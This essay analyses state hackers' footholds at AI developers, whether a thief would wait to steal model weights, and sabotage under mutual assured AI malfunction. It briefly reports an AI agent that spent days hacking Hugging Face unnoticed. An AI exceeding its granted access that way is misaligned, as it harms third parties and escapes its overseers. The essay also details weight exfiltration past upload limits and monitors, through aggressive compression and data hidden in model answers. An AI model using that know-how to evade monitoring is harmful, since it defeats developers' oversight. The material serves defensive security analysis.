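RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop:

- **Level 1:** amateurs.
- **Level 2:** professional hackers who look for easy opportunities.
- **Level 3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- **Level 4:** most standard operations by leading state hacking organisations and others of similar skill.
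- **Level 5:** most top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations.

RAND makes a weaker claim for level 5 than for the other levels, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop these operations.

RAND based the levels on the literature and on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The experts mostly agreed about what amateurs and criminals could do, but disagreed much more about states. Levels 4 and 5, which matter most for a threat like Volt Typhoon, are therefore the least certain part of the scale. A state also may not always need its best methods. The hackers in Littleton came in through a firewall flaw that already had a patch, and a company at level 3 should have installed it.

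On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper they were "not even fully" at that level (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026). Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, and that the company limits what it publishes about its defences to avoid helping attackers (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026).

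That is a fair objection to the exact score, but Anthropic had already conceded the more important point. According to Faisal, its August risk report described state hackers who combine several new zero-days, along with sophisticated insiders, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no leading developer could yet stop them. OpenAI appears to have published no level for itself. In its framework for dangerous capabilities, it promises extra security for models that reach a "critical" threshold, even if it uses them only internally, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds the details vague or missing.

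The same essay puts leading developers at roughly level 3 and credits Anthropic with some steps towards level 4. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on certain systems and limits how much data can leave its network. The limit on outgoing data could seriously hinder theft, since a thief would have to get terabytes of a leading model's weights out unnoticed. It would do much less to expose an intruder who isn't copying anything yet.

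### What the lack of a public case proves

The public would learn of a dormant foothold at an AI developer only if someone found it and then disclosed it. Neither step is likely enough for the lack of public reports to be very reassuring.

RAND writes that most advanced, persistent hacking groups stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check that claim, but hackers stayed hidden in some American utilities for five years, which is a reason to take it seriously. AI developers became much more attractive targets after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. If hackers entered one in early 2023 and stayed hidden for as long, they would be discovered in 2028.

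An AI company should find intruders sooner than a small-town utility would because it has far more security staff, but that doesn't guarantee it will. According to AsiaOne, American officials suspect Chinese hackers of having breached sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. In July 2026, OpenAI reportedly failed to notice that its own AI agent had spent days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, until after someone had notified the FBI (Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026)). Monitoring around model weights may be stricter than it was around that agent, but a stolen password that nobody uses is also much harder to detect than days of hacking.

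A developer that found an intruder might not disclose it. The public learned about the 2023 forum break-in more than a year later, and only because two people spoke to a newspaper. Publicly traded American companies must report hacks that are material to investors, but each company decides what is material. California's law on advanced AI, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, and the report goes to a state agency, not to the public. That requirement would not cover an intruder who had gained access but taken nothing.

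Governments might warn the public about an intrusion even if the AI developer does not, as they have issued warnings about Volt Typhoon and distillation. But they are much less willing to name victims. The public knows about the Littleton intrusion, for example, because the utility disclosed it. There are so few leading AI developers that a public warning would come close to naming the victim, so officials might prefer to warn the other developers privately.

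The lack of a public case is strong evidence against a foothold only if discovery and disclosure are both likely. Suppose a person initially thinks there is a 50% chance that some state has a foothold at a leading AI developer. If there is a 40% chance that someone would have found a foothold by now, and a 50% chance that the public would have heard about the discovery, then a foothold would have led to a public case only 20% of the time. The absence of one therefore lowers the person's estimate from 50% to 44%. If the chances of discovery and disclosure were both 80%, the estimate would fall to 26%. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the true ones.

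The lack of evidence can't raise the estimate either. Someone who starts at 5% should end up at about 4% under the first set of assumptions, and treating the lack of evidence as a sign that the intruders are hiding well would be a mistake.

The evidence is slightly better on whether anyone is already using stolen weights. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the six Chinese companies' strategy, and say that Moonshot AI took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a recent model. A company that had that model's weights would have little reason to collect its answers through middlemen, which suggests that these companies, at least, were not working from stolen copies of the newest American models. An intelligence agency could still have a copy that it doesn't share with them, or a working password that it hasn't yet used.

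## Whether the pattern carries over to the theft of AI model weights

A state with a working password at an AI developer would have to decide when to use it. A saboteur in a water utility is waiting for a crisis, but a state planning to steal model weights would have to guess how fast the models will improve and whether it could steal from the developer more than once.

### The argument for a patient thief

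The case for waiting rests on five premises:

1. The thief can keep access to the developer's network for a long time.
2. Taking the weights would probably reveal the intrusion and end it.
3. A later model will be worth far more than the current one.
4. The thief can tell which model to wait for.
5. Once the thief acts, they can finish the copy before anyone stops them.

The best-known version of this dilemma comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month account of OpenBrain, an imaginary American AI company. By mid-2026 in the story, Chinese intelligence agencies have a plan to steal OpenBrain's weights, a file of several terabytes on a well-guarded server. They think they can do it, "but perhaps only once", because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. China's leaders wonder whether to steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a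 better one and risk being unable to steal it. They steal Agent-2 in February 2027. Russia tries at about the same time but fails because it waited too long without infiltrating the right places.

"AI 2027" is a forecast, not evidence of what any Chinese official thinks. Kokotajlo and his colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they chose what happens in the story. They later added a note that 2027 was only the most likely year in their forecasts for AI that matches humans across the board. One detail has held up fairly well. The fictional company OpenBrain reaches RAND's security level 3 by mid-2026, and the reviews reported this December put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below that level.

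The record from American infrastructure supports only the first premise, and only partly. Volt Typhoon kept some footholds for at least five years, but in organisations that change slowly and have few security staff. An AI developer keeps adding data centres, so a foothold near the machines that trained last year's model may be far from the ones that will train next year's. The record provides no evidence about the other four premises. The files Volt Typhoon is known to have taken, such as password databases and switchgear diagrams, are tiny compared with a leading model's weights. No public account describes the group moving terabytes out of a victim's network.

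The second premise matters because a thief who could copy the weights unnoticed would lose nothing by taking this model and then the next one too. In the timing model, waiting is worthwhile only when stealth is much lower than persistence. In *AI 2027*, the thieves use an administrator's login to copy pieces of the model from about 25 servers at once. They finish in under two hours, and a monitoring program detects the unusual transfer.

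The third premise allows a rough calculation. Suppose stealing the weights would end the thief's access, the access has a 90% chance of lasting another year, and the thief values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain today. Waiting a year is then the better choice if next year's model is worth more than about 1.23 times this year's. If the access has only a 50% chance of lasting, next year's model has to be worth more than about 2.2 times as much. AI is improving so quickly that a thief might expect next year's model to exceed either threshold.

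A thief who waits because he expects next year's model to be better would have the same reason to wait every year, and would never steal anything. Something has to end the wait, such as better defences, slower progress or a model so far ahead that owning it settles the contest. The last of these assumes that a single model could be decisive, which Michael Mazarr rejects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* because he expects progress to come in many small steps. It also assumes that the thief would recognise that model, though someone reading the developer's internal test results would have a better chance than an outsider.

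### Reasons not to wait

A stolen model is useful immediately. In the story, Agent-1's weights would speed up Chinese AI research by nearly 50%, and a year of faster research could produce a better Chinese model even if the spies never regained access. The argument for waiting is that Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, so stealing it later would be worth giving up the smaller gain from Agent-1 now. These figures are fictional, and nobody has the real figures needed to make this choice.

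The advantage from a stolen copy also wouldn't last long. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that people generally put China's best AI about seven months behind America's. If so, Chinese developers would match a stolen copy of the best American model on their own in about seven months. The gap may be smaller for some tasks. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, drew attention in June for matching models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as agents.

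This objection suggests that no model is worth years of waiting, because a better one always follows. But it also gives a thief a reason to wait, because a thief who can gain only seven months' advantage would want those months to fall when they matter most, for example during a war or just as AI systems take over most of the work of AI research.

An early theft would also teach the thief how the developer builds its models and how to run one. In *AI 2027*, China's leading developer has to rush to get Agent-2 running efficiently, and practice on Agent-1 would have helped. But spies can learn a good deal of this without stealing the weights. In the scenario, they have been inside OpenBrain for years, reading about its methods and sometimes taking code. Code is easier to steal than the weights, and its theft is harder to notice.

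A foothold in a water utility yields almost nothing until the day of the attack, whereas an intruder at an AI developer can profit from the access while saving the weights for later, though at a greater risk of discovery.

Defences may improve while a thief waits, as the Russians in the story find out. This seems the strongest reason for a thief to hurry, because the developer has some control over how much its defences improve. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data are a step towards better defences. Hackers' tools are improving too, partly because of AI, but the developer can use its best model for defence before a thief can use it for attack.

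Distillation offers a substitute for theft. Anthropic argues in an essay about the AI race up to 2028 that distillation and evasion of export controls on chips have let Chinese developers stay close behind American ones, and that closing both routes might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping people from copying its models, but it is probably right that these routes help. If so, a Chinese intelligence agency has less need to risk valuable access by stealing weights today. But if the United States closed both routes, a stolen model would save its new owner a year or two instead of seven months, so theft would become more tempting.

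Finally, the thief still needs chips to run the stolen model. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* raises the possibility that China's shortage of computing power would keep it from competing even with the same models. In the story, China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, so it could run far fewer copies than OpenBrain. A shortage makes any theft less valuable, but it may also favour delay, since a government that is building large data centres could reasonably wait until they are ready. An intelligence agency that only wants help finding software flaws needs far fewer chips and has less reason to wait.

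These objections make it unlikely that a state would leave its access to an AI developer almost unused for five years, though they do not show that it should steal the weights immediately. More plausibly, the intruder would read documents and code, keep checking that it can still reach the weights, and steal them when it seems about to lose that access or when the next model looks unusually good.

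### From access to a finished copy

Thieves who reach an AI model's weights still have to transfer a very large file out of the network, while saboteurs who reach a utility's pump controls need to send only a few commands.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes a daily limit on the data leaving a data centre, enforced across every outgoing connection. Even an intruder who controls all the machines inside can't send more than the limit allows. At 50 gigabytes a day, copying a 1,000-gigabyte model would take at least 20 days.

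A thief can shorten the transfer time by compressing the model's weights. Developers already compress models, but they need the compressed version to run quickly. A thief doesn't, because they can repair the damage afterwards with some extra training on their own computers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that this allows compression of more than 16 times with little loss. At 16 times, the terabyte shrinks to 62.5 gigabytes and takes 1.25 days to transfer.

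The evidence comes from small models. One with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) was compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter. After retraining on about 0.01% as much text as its developers had originally used, its accuracy on a broad knowledge test was only 1.6% lower. The result was less impressive for a model with 7 billion parameters and much less retraining. At 1.52 bits per parameter, it scored 48.5 on the same test, where guessing earns about 25, although a leading older method reached only 34.

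Brown and colleagues also found signs that larger models compress better, and suggest that one with 70 billion parameters might shrink by a factor of 160. They based that estimate on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and did not test whether the model still worked. The 1.25 days may also be too low, because developers often store the numbers in 8 bits or fewer instead of 16. If the terabyte file is already in 8 bits, compressing it to the same final size per parameter shrinks it by a factor of only 8, and the copy takes 2.5 days.

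The difference between days and weeks matters because every extra day is another chance to catch the thief. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed daily chance of detection. If that chance is 5%, a thief has a 36% chance of going unnoticed for 20 days, but a 94% chance of going unnoticed for 1.25 days. The 5% is an illustration. A real developer's chance of detecting the thief would depend on what the thief was doing, and it might rise sharply after the first suspicious sign.

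A limit of 50 gigabytes may also be unrealistic for a popular model, because the developer has to send answers to its customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size, so a limit alone would delay a thief by about a day. In a discussion of the same proposal, a commenter estimated that the model and the daily output of one data centre are each between 1 and 10 terabytes. The developer could set a lower limit by compressing the text before sending it, or by keeping the model in a place with few users. Keeping users few is easiest before release, when the developer's lead over a thief is also largest.

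If data can leave only in the model's answers to customers, the thief has to hide the weights in those answers. In the setting that Brown and colleagues study, the thief already controls the server, opens fake accounts and asks the model questions. The answers look normal, but their wording encodes pieces of the stolen file. The thief can use only the answers sent to accounts they control, and only a fraction of each answer, so they get far less than the full daily allowance. The 20-day figure in the example therefore applies only if the thief can use the whole connection.

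*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check a model's answers for hidden weight data. A model's choice of words varies slightly between runs even when nothing is wrong, so the method calculates how likely each word is given that normal variation. Words that are too unlikely may be carrying hidden data. The method also limits how much data a clever thief can hide without being detected. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) extends this work with statistics designed for constant monitoring, in which a defender checks the results repeatedly. Such checks make slow, quiet theft harder, which pushes a thief back towards faster theft that is easier to notice.

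### Sabotage of AI projects

Volt Typhoon is a closer parallel to sabotaging an AI project than to stealing a model. A saboteur can do the slow work in advance, doesn't have to get a large file out, and may need the access only once.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects states to consider sabotaging a rival's effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state that saw a rival about to succeed would fear that the rival would dominate everyone else or lose control of the AI, and would sabotage the project first. It also argues that the prospect of sabotage would discourage both sides from racing. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

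"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of increasingly drastic actions, starting with spying on a developer's messages, staff and buildings. The next step is covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often, which also includes the theft of weights. Then come open cyber attacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, followed by missiles and a wider conflict.

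A state would time covert and open sabotage differently. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so engineers with a disappointing model may never suspect an intruder. A saboteur who can stay hidden has little reason to wait, and could spoil one run after another, much as Stuxnet damaged centrifuges. Cutting the power would reveal the intruder at once, so a state would save that for a run it considered a serious threat.

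A state might be able to disrupt an AI developer without entering its network. Data centres need electricity and cooling, and Volt Typhoon's known victims include energy and water organisations. There is no public evidence that the group chose any of them because they serve a data centre, and its oldest footholds date from 2019 or earlier, well before the current AI boom. But a foothold in a utility that supplies a data centre could be used to cut off its power or water, even if the group gained that foothold for another reason.

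A short power cut might achieve little, because developers save copies of a model as they train it and would lose only the work since the last copy. In the wartime cases, power usually returned within hours. Destroying electrical transformers or cooling equipment would cause a longer delay. Months of unnoticed tampering with the training data might be worse, because the developer would not know which saved copies to trust.

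*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on AI data centres, because preparing to disrupt rivals' technology is part of their job even when little is at stake. This is plausible and fits the reports about American plans for Iran's power grid. But the argument is based on how such organisations behave, and no public case shows that one of them has a foothold at an AI developer to prepare such an attack.

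The critics mostly doubt that a state would know when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear missiles in the air are unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and no particular step obviously calls for sabotage. They add that an attack might fail, or the developer might rebuild and move its training elsewhere. The United States has also said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyber attack with nuclear weapons, which is a strong reason to hesitate.

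Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the point at which AI systems carry out AI research without people is a usable red line. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They also say that deterrence can work without exact red lines, and note that no cyber attack has taken down the American power grid although nobody has defined what would trigger retaliation. This example supports their argument less than they suggest, because whatever has prevented such an attack did not stop Volt Typhoon from entering energy companies and staying there. A vague threat may therefore deter an attack without deterring preparation for one.

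Poor intelligence could also make prepared access dangerous to its owner. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake it for a push towards superintelligence and set off an unnecessary attack. Analysts could also miss a real advance, since the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) early on in RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr later summed up their fear as a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

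Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument for MAIM. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would sabotage American AI and delay it by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The whole sequence therefore has about a 25% chance. The chance of serious sabotage, which matters more to an AI developer, is 42%, the product of the first two estimates. These are one analyst's guesses, and they cover everything from hacking to nuclear strikes, so the chance of sabotage through long-held network access is lower.

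Delaney also notes that a state which can keep stealing its rival's models has less reason to sabotage them, because it never falls far behind. Better protection for the weights could therefore push some states from theft to sabotage. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a gloomier result with a simple game between the United States and China. The best joint outcome comes when both cooperate, but in a single round each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. This result depends on the payoffs the model assumes, so it can't show how likely real governments are to behave this way.

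Some writers therefore worry that AI projects could become too secure. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could deter one another only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney lists stopping short of RAND's security level 5 as one option for people who favour MAIM. By contrast, Frelinger and Mueller want to make American AI development resilient enough to survive disruption (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026).

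For a developer, this conflict is smaller than it looks. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want strong protection for weights, to keep terrorists from getting them. A developer can make a model very hard to copy while its data centre still depends on an outside power line that a determined state could cut. It also can't leave a hole in its network that only responsible governments could use, because criminals would find it too.

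### What an AI developer could do

A sensible time to search for hidden access is just before a major training run, because the developer knows when the run will start and the intruder may not. An intruder removed then would have to regain access while the new model is being trained. Searchers would look for accounts that sign in at odd hours, administrator accounts that nobody can explain and machines that contact unfamiliar addresses. This would catch an intruder who is reading code or working out how to reach the weights. It would probably miss a stolen password that nobody has used for months, and it might miss an employee who copies files they are allowed to open, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that nobody is there.

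Replacing credentials protects against a stolen password that hasn't been used yet, because the old password stops working whether or not anyone knew about the theft. The developer also has to replace digital keys and certificates, including those that let one program sign in to another. But an intruder who still controls a machine inside the network can steal the new passwords as staff type them. Replacing passwords also doesn't stop an employee who has a legitimate login, and the thieves in *AI 2027* rely on such a login.

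Rebuilding systems from clean copies removes hidden software and altered settings, so it should be done at the same time as the password change. Littleton's utility did this, but a company with many thousands of servers can't easily stop work to rebuild them all. It could instead train the next model on new machines that share no accounts with the old ones. A rebuild doesn't fix a compromised supplier or an undiscovered flaw, and it doesn't remove any relay network the hackers use outside the victim's systems.

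All three measures make it harder for an intruder to keep access, but a thief who expects a thorough clean-up before every big training run has a reason to steal the current model first. The developer should therefore keep the date of the clean-up secret and have its limits on outgoing data in place before the clean-up begins.

Limits on how fast data can leave the network slow even an intruder nobody has detected. They would stretch the two-hour theft in AI 2027 to days or weeks, and OpenBrain later closes many of its fast connections for this reason. They do little to protect research ideas or code, which are small enough to slip out, and they don't stop sabotage or someone carrying out a disk. The delay also helps only if the developer uses it to catch the thief. If nobody is watching, a thief who needs 20 days will still get the model.

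A thief who loses access after copying half a model can resume where they left off if they get back in, so frequent clean-ups don't necessarily stop a slow transfer. One possible answer is what Brown and colleagues call a moving target defence, in which the defender keeps changing parts of the system. If the changes affected the weights file, pieces copied in March might not fit with pieces copied in April.

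They prefer a cheaper measure, a hidden mark in the weights that lets the developer prove where a stolen copy came from. It would help against a company that sells a stolen model, but would do little against an intelligence agency that keeps the copy on its own computers, where the developer can't examine it.

Developers can also keep the weights encrypted while the chips are using them, so that controlling the server isn't enough to read them. This would block many intruders, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warned that existing chips might not withstand a well-resourced state. In the story, the thieves extract the encryption keys from the chips' protected area.

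No developer can do all of this alone. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere what would most improve AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first, and sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second. Several of the writers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that some of their recommendations could bring it business. Sharing intelligence is a less self-serving proposal and the most likely to help with a foothold that nobody is using, because American intelligence agencies may learn of it from the attackers' side, as partly happened with Volt Typhoon.
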